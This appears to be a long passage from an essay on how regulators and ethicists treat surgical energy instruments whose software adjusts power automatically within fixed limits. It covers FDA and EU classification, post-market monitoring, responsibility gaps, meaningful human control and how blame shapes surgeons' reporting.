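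The answer depends partly on how broadly the reviewer phrases the question. It seems fairer to ask whether whoever sets the power recognises fragile tissue, which applies to both versions, than to ask whether the algorithm does, which applies only to the automatic one. But with the broader question, the manufacturer has to show at step 5 that its software recognises fragile tissue as well as surgeons do, and the file on the manual version probably doesn't record how well surgeons do it.

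An algorithm that can only lower the power from the level the surgeon chose would probably pass step 4, since she has already accepted a higher power. Its worst error would be a slow cut or a poor seal. Software that can raise the power from 1 to 5 without her agreement should be less likely to pass. Because the limits are the same in both cases, the reviewer should judge the software by how much of the surgeon's choice it takes over.

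Direct evidence from patients at step 5 would require a large, expensive trial. If surgeons and software both burn 20 patients in 10,000, a trial would need about 31,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the software burns fewer than 30 in 10,000. If the FDA accepted proof that it burns fewer than 40, about 7,800 in each group would be enough. By law the FDA must consider the "least burdensome" way of showing equivalence, as its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains. Reviewers are therefore likely to rely on bench tests, animal tests and substitute measures such as the width of the heat-damaged tissue.

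### Two precedents

In Ethicon's adaptive shears, software takes over part of the power adjustment. The shears reached the US market through a 510(k) submission without any data from patients. That is a fairly light review, but the algorithm could only turn the power down.

Once the adaptive shears were on sale, other manufacturers could compare their own instruments with them, as Asensus did for the ultrasonic instrument that its Senhance robot holds. Each comparison may be reasonable, but small losses of safety can add up from one device to the next. Suppose a new device can pass while burning up to 0.05 percentage points more patients than its predicate. If the first device burns 0.2% of patients and each successor uses the whole allowance, the fourth successor will burn 0.4%, even though every successor passed.

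Insulin pumps were regulated differently. Ordinary pumps are Class II devices, but the FDA treated Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which adjusted the background dose of insulin automatically, as a Class III device and granted it premarket approval in 2016. In December 2019 the agency authorised Control-IQ through the De Novo route, and it now puts controllers of that type in Class II, subject to special conditions. The evidence for Control-IQ included the six-month trial against ordinary pumps.

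The FDA accepted pig and bench data for software that lowered an instrument's output, but wanted human trials for software that chose insulin doses day and night. It moved the insulin software to a lower regulatory class within about three years, once it had more experience and a randomised comparison with manual adjustment. The maximum dose does not seem to have determined these decisions.

### Adding the software to an instrument already on sale

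A manufacturer might also add automatic adjustment to existing generators through a software update. Under US regulations, it must file a new 510(k) if the update "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or makes a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer itself first judges whether the update meets either condition.

The FDA advises manufacturers to consider first why they are changing a device's software. A change meant to improve patients' results significantly or to reduce a known risk probably requires a new submission. For other changes, the manufacturer should assess whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for better or worse, and then look for unintended consequences. For example, an operating system upgrade can disrupt other code in the device.

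A company that relies on the same-limits argument has a problem whether or not it claims that its software improves safety. If it advertises the automatic version as safer, it has more or less conceded that it needs a new 510(k). If it says the software makes no difference to safety because the limits are the same, it has to defend that claim in a risk assessment that covers new hazards as well as old ones, and it gives surgeons less reason to buy the update. It could still argue that the software saves effort without affecting patients, but only if it can show that the software chooses settings about as well as surgeons do.

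Updates that don't need a new submission still fall under the FDA's quality rules. The company must review, approve and document each change and let FDA inspectors see the records. Even a "tweak" or a "hot fix" counts as a design change. A repair after a recall may need a new 510(k) if it alters the device instead of restoring it to its original specification. For example, a company that rewrote a faulty pressure algorithm in an insufflator might need one.

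Manufacturers can also ask for permission in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a description of future changes and how the company will test them, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission each time. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Covington, the first such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. A plan for the imagined instrument might allow the company to refine how the software reads tissue, provided that the maximum power stayed the same and the new version did at least as well on a fixed set of test tissues. Without the testing condition, the plan would rely on the argument that patients are equally safe as long as the limits are the same.

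### What makers of closed-loop devices have to consider

In its 2023 guidance, the FDA sorts the hazards of closed-loop devices into those that come from the patient, the device and the user. For patient hazards, it recommends that manufacturers identify how the device's method differs from accepted care. For example, a doctor may rely on a full assessment of the patient while the device uses one measurement. This recommendation concerns the adjustment rule and the measurements it uses, so a manufacturer could not satisfy it by showing that the safety limits are the same.

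Device hazards include delays, cyberattacks and parts that no longer meet their specifications. A sensor accurate enough for a monitor may also be too inaccurate to control treatment. When a manufacturer builds a blood pressure monitor into a closed-loop device, the FDA therefore suggests checking the monitor's recalls and reported problems, and considering what they would mean when software acts on the readings.

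The user hazards, such as automation bias, arise when a clinician moves from an active role to a passive one. The FDA recommends testing whether users can respond when the device enters its fallback mode. It also recommends collecting data during clinical studies on how users respond to faults, because some errors are hard to predict until people use the device in realistic conditions. It suggests warning the user when the device has delivered its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its target. In the earlier example of a baby whose lung is slowly collapsing, this warning would come only once the oxygen had reached 100%, so the nurse would also need a display of how far the oxygen had risen.

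The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law. It leaves open which class a closed-loop device belongs to and makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. It may not cover the imagined instrument, because the FDA defines closed-loop devices by their use of a sensor that measures something physiological in the patient. Ethicon's adaptive shears monitor the blade, so they probably fall outside the definition. A generator that measured the tissue itself might fall inside it, even though a surgeon would have to supervise both devices in much the same way.

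### The FDA's plans for robots and AI

The FDA issued draft guidance on robotically assisted surgical devices in September 2026. The 50-page document covers subjects including latency, control of the instruments' motion and position, software, cybersecurity, clinical data and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). Latency and position control mainly concern whether a robot does what the surgeon tells it to do. The FDA's general page on these devices, *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, likewise describes them as a means for the surgeon to control and move instruments.

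The FDA scheduled a separate workshop on robots that act by themselves for 2 and 3 December 2026. In its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and others to discuss their experience. It was evidently still gathering views on how to weigh the benefits and risks. Remote operation belongs on the same agenda, although a surgeon still makes every decision, because in both cases the person in charge may be badly placed to help when something goes wrong.

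Manufacturers want looser rules for surgical robots. Targeted News Service lists a letter of 23 November from the Advanced Medical Technology Association, an industry group, urging the FDA to make its draft guidance on robotic surgery devices more risk-based and less prescriptive. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups also asked for narrower cybersecurity requirements and raised questions about animal testing and simulation. Simulation matters for automatic adjustment because it can test software on thousands of varied simulated patients, including rare cases that a small trial would miss. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA has put AI and surgical robots among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

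The FDA has gone further in grading autonomy for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and does not bind the agency. The paper would not cover an instrument's power algorithm, which would not normally be generative AI, but its way of grading risk bears directly on the same-limits argument. The grade depends on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be. The table uses examples from Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

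| What the software does | Less serious consequences | More serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

Two instruments with the same limits rank about the same for consequences, because the worst power either can deliver is the same. Automatic adjustment still ranks higher for independence, so under this approach equal limits do not guarantee equal risk. Narrower limits would help by making the consequences of a wrong choice less serious.

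It is unclear what a higher grade would require. Covington notes that the FDA has not explained how the grid corresponds to Classes I to III, or how much scrutiny each region would receive. One of several kinds of test the FDA describes is "shadow deployment", in which software runs during real care but clinicians do not see its output. A manufacturer could install the adjustment algorithm in the manual version, let surgeons set the power as usual, and record what the software would have chosen.

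Shadow deployment would cheaply reveal many disagreements between surgeon and software without exposing anyone to the software's errors. However, it tests the software's first choices well and its later ones less reliably. Suppose that one second into a cut the surgeon uses level 3 and the software would have used level 5. From then on, the tissue is cooler than it would have been under the software, so the later readings differ from those the software would have received.

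The FDA also asks whether to compare software with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. In the earlier example, surgeons recognised 70% of fragile patients. Software that recognised 75% would do better than the typical surgeon, but an expert panel reviewing the same cases without time pressure might recognise 95%. The same software could therefore pass or fail depending on the comparison. For a patient who would otherwise have an ordinary surgeon, the median is the more relevant standard.

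### Higher classes for automation in Europe

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation uses 22 rules to sort devices into four classes, I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 9, a device that treats patients with energy in a potentially hazardous way is Class IIb, which would fit a surgical generator with manual power settings. Under Rule 22, a powered treatment device is Class III if it has a built-in diagnostic function that significantly determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's examples are closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

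| Device | A person decides | The device decides |
|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Class IIb | Class III |
| Insulin pump | Class IIb | Class III |
| Surgical energy instrument | Class IIb | Class III if Rule 22 applies |

The defibrillators show how little the size of the output matters under Rule 22. With a manual defibrillator, a hospital doctor reads the patient's heart rhythm and decides whether to give a shock, while an automated defibrillator reads the rhythm itself. Both can deliver the same energy. Only the automated one is safe for untrained bystanders to use, which is why it saves lives, yet it is in the higher class. Its software could fail to recognise a rhythm that needs a shock, and an untrained bystander could not correct the error.

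Whether Rule 22 covers the imagined instrument is debatable. If the software judges from its reading that the tissue is fragile and changes the power, it is making something like a diagnosis. The manufacturer could reply that the software only regulates the instrument, as a thermostat regulates an oven, while the surgeon manages the patient. That second description seems to fit Ethicon's adaptive shears better.

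For a Class III device, an independent body designated by a member state must examine the manufacturer's documents more closely than for lower classes, and the manufacturer normally has to run a clinical investigation in patients. It can avoid the investigation if the device is a modified version of its own earlier product and the two are equivalent. The technical properties that the Regulation lists for this comparison include both the intensity of the energy and the software algorithms. Identical limits help the manufacturer with the energy, but it would still have to show that the devices are equivalent despite the new algorithm.

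The classes above are those of the Regulation as adopted in 2017. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broad revision intended to reduce the burden on manufacturers, including changes to how some devices are classified. Standalone software has its own rule, so relaxing that rule would not by itself move closed-loop devices out of Rule 22.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a requirement for human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, which includes understanding a system's limits, staying alert to automation bias, disregarding or reversing its output, and stopping it safely. AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as Class III devices do. The Act originally applied these duties to AI in medical devices from August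 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028 at the latest, and in December it proposed that most of these requirements no longer apply directly to medical devices.

Article 14 would also not apply to some automatic adjustment. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer outputs from inputs, and it does not aim to cover software that merely carries out rules written by people. The definition probably includes a program that learned from thousands of cuts, but not one that shuts off the power when the blade passes a fixed temperature. The surgeon has no more time to intervene with the fixed rule than with the learned program, and a stop button will not protect the patient from either if the burn happens before the surgeon can react.

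### Monitoring after release

Trials before sale can't detect rare harms, so regulators also need to find out what happens afterwards. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asked whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring later. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, strongly favours this trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The firm's clients would save money, but the argument has merit, especially for software that the manufacturer updates often.

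The trade also exposes patients to the uncertainty. Suppose surgeons perform 10,000 operations a year with the automatic version, and the software burns 40 patients in 10,000 instead of the expected 20. The first quarter would then have about 10 burns instead of 5. If the company investigated whenever a quarter had 10 or more burns, it would have a 54% chance of noticing the problem in that quarter, and a 3% chance of a false alarm if the software were as safe as expected. After a year, an alarm set at 30 burns would catch the problem about 95% of the time, but by then about 20 extra patients would have been burned.

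These figures assume that hospitals report every burn. If they reported only half, the count would be 20 instead of 40, which is the number the company expected. Relying on monitoring would then be worse than running a small trial with careful follow-up.

More frequent events can provide an earlier warning. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices log their variables, changes of mode and the number of times clinicians intervene. If surgeons normally override the software in 2% of operations, the company would expect about 17 overrides a month, and a rise to 33 would be easy to notice. A fall is harder to interpret, because the software could have improved or surgeons could have stopped paying attention.

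### Autonomy as a separate risk

Regulators could instead ignore who adjusts the setting and judge every device by its limits and results. A patient has no obvious reason to prefer a burn caused by a surgeon to one caused by software. Requiring more evidence for software can also keep a safer device off the market while surgeons continue to injure patients at the same rate. Surgeons themselves don't have to prove that they choose settings well.

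Regulators must usually decide before they have the results. Suppose the software would burn either 10 or 40 patients a year, compared with 20 for surgeons, and another year of review would show which. Releasing it now would spare 10 patients if it is better and burn 20 more if it is worse, so waiting is better only if the chance that it is worse exceeds one in three. This calculation leaves out monitoring, which could stop a bad version before the year was over and so strengthen the case for early release. It also leaves out the cost of the review, which might stop a small company from making the device.

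One in three may be a reasonable estimate for an untested algorithm that takes over a difficult decision, but it is much too high for one that has performed well in a large trial. Autonomy is therefore a useful warning sign when evidence is scarce, and regulators should give it less weight as evidence accumulates. The FDA's treatment of insulin software fits this pattern. Rule 22 fits it less well, because good results do not lower a device's risk class.

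Rule 22 also makes no allowance for narrow limits. When the limits are so narrow that it hardly matters to patients who adjusts the device, an extensive trial would be hard to justify. The FDA's grid is better here, since software with narrow limits would score low on consequences. A good rule would depend on how much harm a bad choice could do, how much of the choice the software makes, and how much evidence already exists about the software's choices.

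### Keeping a surgeon nominally in control

Grading devices by autonomy gives manufacturers a reason to keep a surgeon nominally involved. If the software displays "level 4" and waits for the surgeon to press a button before applying it, the company can describe it as giving advice or as acting under supervision. Both are graded as less autonomous than software that acts alone. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's paper treats software under continuous clinician supervision differently from fully autonomous software.

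Similar incentives exist outside generative AI. In the US, some software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device. To decide this, the FDA considers, among other things, whether a professional can independently evaluate the software's output, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. A program that processes an instrument's own sensor readings would generally remain a device. Still, a manufacturer can expect an easier review if a clinician appears to make the final decision.

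Regulation sometimes leads to a safer product. In December 2025 the FDA used the ordinary 510(k) route to clear UpDoc, a product with a language model that works under clinicians' supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment. This design gave the manufacturer a narrower, more predictable product to defend, and clinicians could reasonably check it.

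A confirmation button on the energy instrument could do the opposite. A surgeon in the middle of a cut would have a second or less to consider each suggestion, and after a few hundred good ones she might press the button out of habit. The patient would then get the software's choice slightly later, and the company would have avoided a trial. The button could also make things worse by taking her eyes off the tissue.

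The FDA seems aware of the problem, at least for advice. It says in its discussion paper that adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation does not make the recommendation less directive, because the agency looks at the substance. It could treat confirmation buttons the same way. A log showing that surgeons accepted 99.9% of suggestions within half a second would be grounds to suspect that they were not reviewing them, but not proof, since nearly all the suggestions might have been right.

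The test described earlier, with planted errors in simulated operations, would settle whether surgeons effectively supervise the software. If they rejected 90% of the wrong suggestions, the FDA would have good reason to treat the software as supervised, but if they rejected 10%, it should review the instrument as an automatic one, regardless of how the button is labeled.

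## Who is responsible for an automatic adjustment

A surgeon who confirms the software's suggestions out of habit adds nothing to the patient's safety, but the log will record her agreement to each one. If a suggestion injures the patient, her colleagues may blame her. Whether they should is a question of *responsibility*, which here means that a person can fairly be praised or blamed for an act. *Accountability* means having to explain an act to others and face the consequences, and *liability* means having a legal duty to compensate for harm.

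A person can be accountable without being to blame. In *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, Giubilini (2025) discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but he still owes the family an explanation and at least an apology. On the account Giubilini uses, people are accountable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to prevent it. Doctors have a professional duty to protect their patients, so they may have to explain injuries they could not have avoided.

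### Control, knowledge and five candidates for blame

Philosophers usually think it is fair to blame someone only if she met two conditions. Under the *control condition*, she had enough power to influence what happened. Under the *knowledge condition*, she knew the relevant facts or could reasonably be expected to know them. So a surgeon who skipped the training isn't excused by not knowing what it covered.

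Suppose radiotherapy years ago left part of a patient's bowel wall thin and fragile. During a later operation, the automatic version of the imagined instrument classifies the tissue in its jaws as normal and selects power level 5. This is within the permitted range of 1 to 5, but the surgeon would have chosen level 2. Within a second, the heat burns a hole in the bowel, and the patient needs another operation.

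| Candidate | Control over the power | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Chose the automatic version and pressed the switch, but had no time to correct level 5 | She knew about the radiotherapy and the instructions warned against using the software on such tissue |
| Programmer | Wrote the adjustment rule, perhaps years earlier | He knew that the rule misread thin tissue and said nothing |
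| Manufacturer | Decided the range, the tests and the warnings | It had reports of similar burns and kept selling the instrument without a warning |
| Hospital | Bought the instrument and decided who could use it | It let surgeons use the instrument without training |
| Regulator | Could have refused clearance or asked for more tests | It overlooked a gap in the evidence that it would normally question |

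Perhaps none of the five did anything wrong. The radiotherapy might be missing from the patient's notes, and the engineers might have tested every kind of tissue that experts told them to test. A surgeon using the manual version could also burn the bowel without being at fault, if nothing had warned her that the wall was thin. But with the automatic version, nobody both saw the tissue and chose the power.

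### The responsibility-gap argument

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would produce such gaps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine tells the operator what it will do and so gives her control. She is responsible if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.
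3. Some machines go on learning during use and change their own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the things these machines do.
5. Society must either give up such machines or face the gap.

Matthias gives the example of a Mars vehicle that learns from its own pictures which ground is hard to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on pictures it collected after landing.

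Matthias also denied that statistics could close the responsibility gap. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. By this standard, even a very large trial of the surgical software would not make anyone responsible for the next burn. That seems too strict, because a surgeon who sets the power by hand also knows only the odds, and people still hold her responsible for taking a bad risk.

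Step 3 doesn't apply to an instrument with a fixed adjustment rule. Such an instrument produces the same power from the same readings every time, and an engineer can replay the readings to find out why the software selected level 5. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) sets out the argument for medicine, and its first premise is also about systems that learn and optimise their performance in real time.

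A neural network that the company trains before sale and then freezes is a harder case. Matthias thought programmers lose some control over any neural network, because they can't read its rule from its internal numbers and can only test how it behaves. But if the network never changes after testing, the tests remain informative. His argument is strongest for an instrument that retrains itself in each hospital. Even then, reliable limits would let the manufacturer predict that no copy will exceed level 5. Any gap in responsibility would concern the choice of a level from 1 to 5, a choice that is also missing from the same-limits argument.

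Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a related argument about weapons. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom to put on trial:

1. It is a condition of fighting a just war that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they disclosed the weapon's limitations, or if it has learned to make choices that they could not predict.
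3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because the officer's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. Using such weapons in war is therefore unethical.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to be responsible for what they do.

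Step 3 requires a weapon that really chooses its own targets. Sparrow accepts that a merely unpredictable weapon may be like long-range artillery. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land in the wrong place, and remains responsible when they do. The surgical instrument is much closer to artillery, because it has no aims of its own and the surgeon accepts a risk by using it. However, she accepts only the risk she has been told about. If the manufacturer told her that the software burned 10 patients in 10,000 when it knew the figure was 40, the manufacturer should take the blame for the additional 30.

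Step 1 is also hard to transfer to surgery. Patients occasionally die from an unforeseeable reaction to an anaesthetic, and this doesn't make surgery unethical. Unlike an enemy soldier, the patient agreed to the operation and expected to benefit from it. Sparrow's remark that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible, and for what reasons, applies better to hospitals. Relatives can receive a full explanation even if nobody was at fault.

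### Whether the gap exists

The philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that there is no responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. On this view, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible human, and if we can't, it would not be fitting to blame anyone and the demand for a culprit is a mistake.

Tigard also points out that human decisions can be as opaque as a program's. *Find the Gap* describes a clinician who misses a diagnosis and can't say why, even in hindsight, but still has to answer for it. Many surgeons would probably struggle to say why they chose level 3 over level 4 for a particular cut, so we can't conclude that nobody is responsible for a program's choice just because the program can't explain it.

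Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some of the harms are blameless and that people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real problem is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. This fits the case of the burned bowel. Somebody at the company decided that the software was ready to sell, and that decision can be reckless or careful even though nobody there decided to burn this patient. In a thesis on unforeseen harms, Porter similarly traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate the task.

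Peter Königs, by contrast, accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but thinks they need not be a problem. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a gap in responsibility means something is missing that ought to be there, so nobody can accept that gaps exist and be indifferent to them. The dispute is partly about the word "gap", since people could agree that nobody was to blame for the burned bowel and still disagree about whether to call that a gap.

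For patients, it matters more whether nobody was at fault or somebody was but the hospital can't find out who. If the instrument kept no record of its readings, the manufacturer could say the surgeon squeezed too hard, the surgeon could say the power was too high, and neither could prove it. Better records could resolve such disputes without settling any philosophical question.

### Many hands, and responsibility accepted in advance

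There may be too many responsible people rather than too few. *Diffused responsibility*, a paper on AI that advises doctors, considers a clinician who follows a mistaken recommendation and harms a patient. The clinician, the company, the developers and even the patient might be blamed. In one variation, the clinician disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. She seems more to blame here because only she had a reason to doubt it.

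Several parties can be responsible for the same automatic adjustment. Suppose the engineers tested the instrument on only three samples of irradiated tissue, the manufacturer mentioned the problem on page 60 of the manual, the hospital cut the training to an hour, and the surgeon didn't read the patient's notes. The surgeon's failure is no less serious because the other three also made mistakes. But with four parties involved, each can blame the others, and the patient may never get an explanation.

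Lang and colleagues want the parties to accept responsibility together. This will probably work better if the parties also agree on who will investigate and report to the patient. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (2022), Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that divide obligations in international trade. For the imagined instrument, such terms might make the manufacturer responsible for the choice of power and the surgeon for where she puts the jaws.

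One person could also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone might agree to take responsibility for an autonomous weapon in exchange for the prestige of a high office. A hospital's head of surgery could likewise agree to answer for whatever the software does within limits she has approved.

Setting the limits seems a natural way to accept responsibility. If a surgeon caps the power at level 3 near a nerve and the software damages the nerve at level 3, she can't say she never permitted it. But limits cap only the worst case, as the example with fragile patients showed, so she would also need evidence about the adjustment rule to know the average risk she was accepting.

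The surgeon's acceptance of responsibility must also be voluntary. A junior surgeon who signs a form because the hospital has bought only the automatic version has accepted little responsibility. Signing gives a surgeon no extra power over the software, so it is a stronger reason to demand an explanation from her than to blame her.

### Gaps that might be welcome

Danaher argues that we should welcome some responsibility gaps. In a tragic choice, every option means giving up something important, as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. Whoever chooses may feel guilty whatever she does, and others may blame her unfairly. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine can choose without distress, but people benefit from this only if they don't then look for someone to blame.

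Danaher restricts the argument to tragic choices and to systems that are reliable and take the competing values into account. Most power settings don't involve a tragic choice. For the patient with the damaged bowel, level 2 was simply better than level 5.

A few automatic adjustments might involve tragic choices. Suppose a surgeon operating on a singer's thyroid must seal a vessel beside the nerve that controls her voice. More heat would make bleeding less likely but put the nerve at greater risk. But the singer can say before the operation which danger worries her more, which seems better than leaving the choice to software. Companies might also describe ordinary mistakes as tragic choices. Danaher discusses a similar objection, that people may delegate decisions to machines to hide their own part in them.

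### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. The *tracking condition* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing condition* requires that the system's actions always be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or operation. Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so automatic adjustment could in principle satisfy both.

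To test for tracking, we can ask whether the device would have behaved differently if the facts had been different in a way that matters. An image classifier that identified wolves by the snow in the background would fail, because it would label a husky standing in snow a wolf. Ethicon's adaptive shears partly pass. A surgeon has good reason to want less power once no tissue remains between the blade and pad, and the generator responds to that change. But she would also want less power if a nerve lay just behind the tissue, and the generator could not detect the nerve from the blade's thermal condition.

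Safety limits don't guarantee tracking. A device that never goes above level 5 responds to one reason, that more power would be too dangerous for anybody, but not to anything about the patient on the table. If the surgeon lowers the maximum to 3 because of the nerve, the device responds to her reason, but only because she noticed the nerve and entered the new limit.

Manual adjustment can fail the same test. A surgeon who leaves the dial at level 3 all day, whatever tissue she is cutting, is not responding to the facts either. If the software recognised 95% of fragile patients and surgeons recognised 70%, as in the earlier example, the software would respond better than the surgeons to patients' fragility, the most important reason here.

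An automatic adjustment can always be traced to whoever wrote the rule and whoever pressed the switch, but it is harder to find a person who understood the system well enough to answer for it. According to Chappell and Teven (2023), in *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, surgeons can't know exactly how machine-learning software works, because even its programmers can't, and they should tell patients so. A surgeon can still know how often the software fails and with which patients, if the manufacturer publishes this. For tracing to work in practice, the instrument would also have to record its readings, the power it selected, the software version and the name of whoever set the limits.

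Verdicchio and Perin's *When Doctors and AI Interact* (2022) analyses human responsibility in terms of meaningful control and due diligence, and opposes fully automated systems in medicine. Due diligence for the imagined instrument might include checking whether its limits suit the patient. However, a device can meet both conditions for meaningful control and still burn more patients than one that doesn't.

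### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame when a whole automated system fails. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, this "protects the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense.

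The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, were in this position. A surgeon using the automatic instrument could easily be in it as well, because she is holding the instrument when it burns the patient, and the engineers are far away. If the instructions say that the surgeon supervises the software, the hospital may ask why she didn't release the switch. But if the tissue burned faster than she could react, she could not have released it in time. The hospital can fairly ask why she used the automatic version on that patient, but not why she didn't react faster.

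When the surgeon had time to react, the test with planted faults could provide a fair standard for judging her. If competent surgeons stop 40 of 100 planted faults, a surgeon who misses one has performed as most of her colleagues would, so blaming her would mean holding her responsible for a weakness in the design.

Doctors themselves sometimes defend concentrating responsibility near the patient. *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 review of AI in gastroenterology, describes responsibility as shared but places ultimate responsibility for patients with healthcare professionals and the institutions that use the AI. Including the institutions makes a big difference because a hospital can refuse to buy an instrument or insist on better records, while a surgeon halfway through an operation has to work with what she has been given.

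A surgeon who clamped the jaws on the wrong tissue might wrongly blame the software's choice of power. A log would protect patients and manufacturers from this excuse, and would also protect surgeons from unfair blame.

### Whether moving responsibility changes safety

Holding people accountable for an injury may change how they act afterwards, and it is most likely to prevent harm when they can remove the cause. Suppose the automatic version burns 20 patients in 10,000. In 16 cases the software applied too much power too fast for anyone to react, and in 4 the surgeon clamped the wrong tissue. If the hospital holds surgeons accountable for all 20 burns, even perfect care will prevent only 4. If the manufacturer is held accountable for the other 16 and improves the adjustment rule enough to halve them, it will prevent 8.

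Accountability can also help people learn. *Find the Gap* argues that appropriate reactions to a clinician's mistake can make her more responsible in future. A surgeon who has to explain a burned bowel to the patient will probably ask about radiotherapy next time. Reproaching the software would achieve nothing, so the engineers have to learn from the mistake. If the hospital just reprimands the surgeon and closes the case, every other hospital keeps the faulty rule.

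Fear of blame can keep people from learning that lesson. In the earlier monitoring example, an alarm had about a 95% chance of detecting within a year that the software burned twice as many patients as expected. If surgeons hid half the burns, that chance would fall to about 2%. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues recommend a standard system for reporting adverse events in robotic surgery, but this will not help much if surgeons expect to be punished for what they report.

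Blame could also distort comparisons between the two versions. A surgeon who reports a burn from the manual version is reporting the result of her own choice, but she may feel that a burn from the automatic version results from the manufacturer's choice. If each version burns 20 patients in 10,000, but surgeons report half the manual burns and all the automatic ones, the automatic version will look twice as dangerous. This bias might disappear if hospitals blamed surgeons equally for both, but only because surgeons would underreport the automatic burns too.

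Surgeons who fear blame may also override the software to protect themselves. The table compares three policies a hospital might adopt, using the earlier assumptions of one dangerous error in 1,000 operations and harm from 1% of unnecessary overrides. The figures for how surgeons would respond are invented.

| What the surgeon has to explain | Errors she catches | Sound operations she overrides | Harms from missed errors | Harms from wrong overrides | Total in 10,000 operations |
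|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 0% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Only errors she missed | 60% | 10% | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Errors she missed and wrong overrides | 60% | 2% | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Under the second policy, the surgeon can protect herself by stopping the software whenever she has any doubt, and patients do worse than if she had no responsibility for the software. The third policy removes that incentive because she must also justify unnecessary overrides.

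A surgeon might also avoid the software altogether. If hospitals forgave surgeons' own mistakes more readily than software mistakes the surgeons had failed to stop, many surgeons would prefer the manual version, even if the software were safer. If the software burned 10 patients in 10,000 and surgeons burned 20, using the manual version in half of operations would bring the overall rate to 15 in 10,000, although the limits and the software were the same.

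Researchers do not seem to have measured how blame affects surgeons' use of software that adjusts energy instruments, so the size of these effects is a guess. A hospital could get some evidence by changing its review policy in some operating theatres before others, then comparing how often surgeons override the software, how often they switch it off and how many patients are injured. Its logs could supply the first two figures, but it would have to count injuries from patients' records, because the policy might also change what surgeons report.

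## Who pays when an adjustment causes harm

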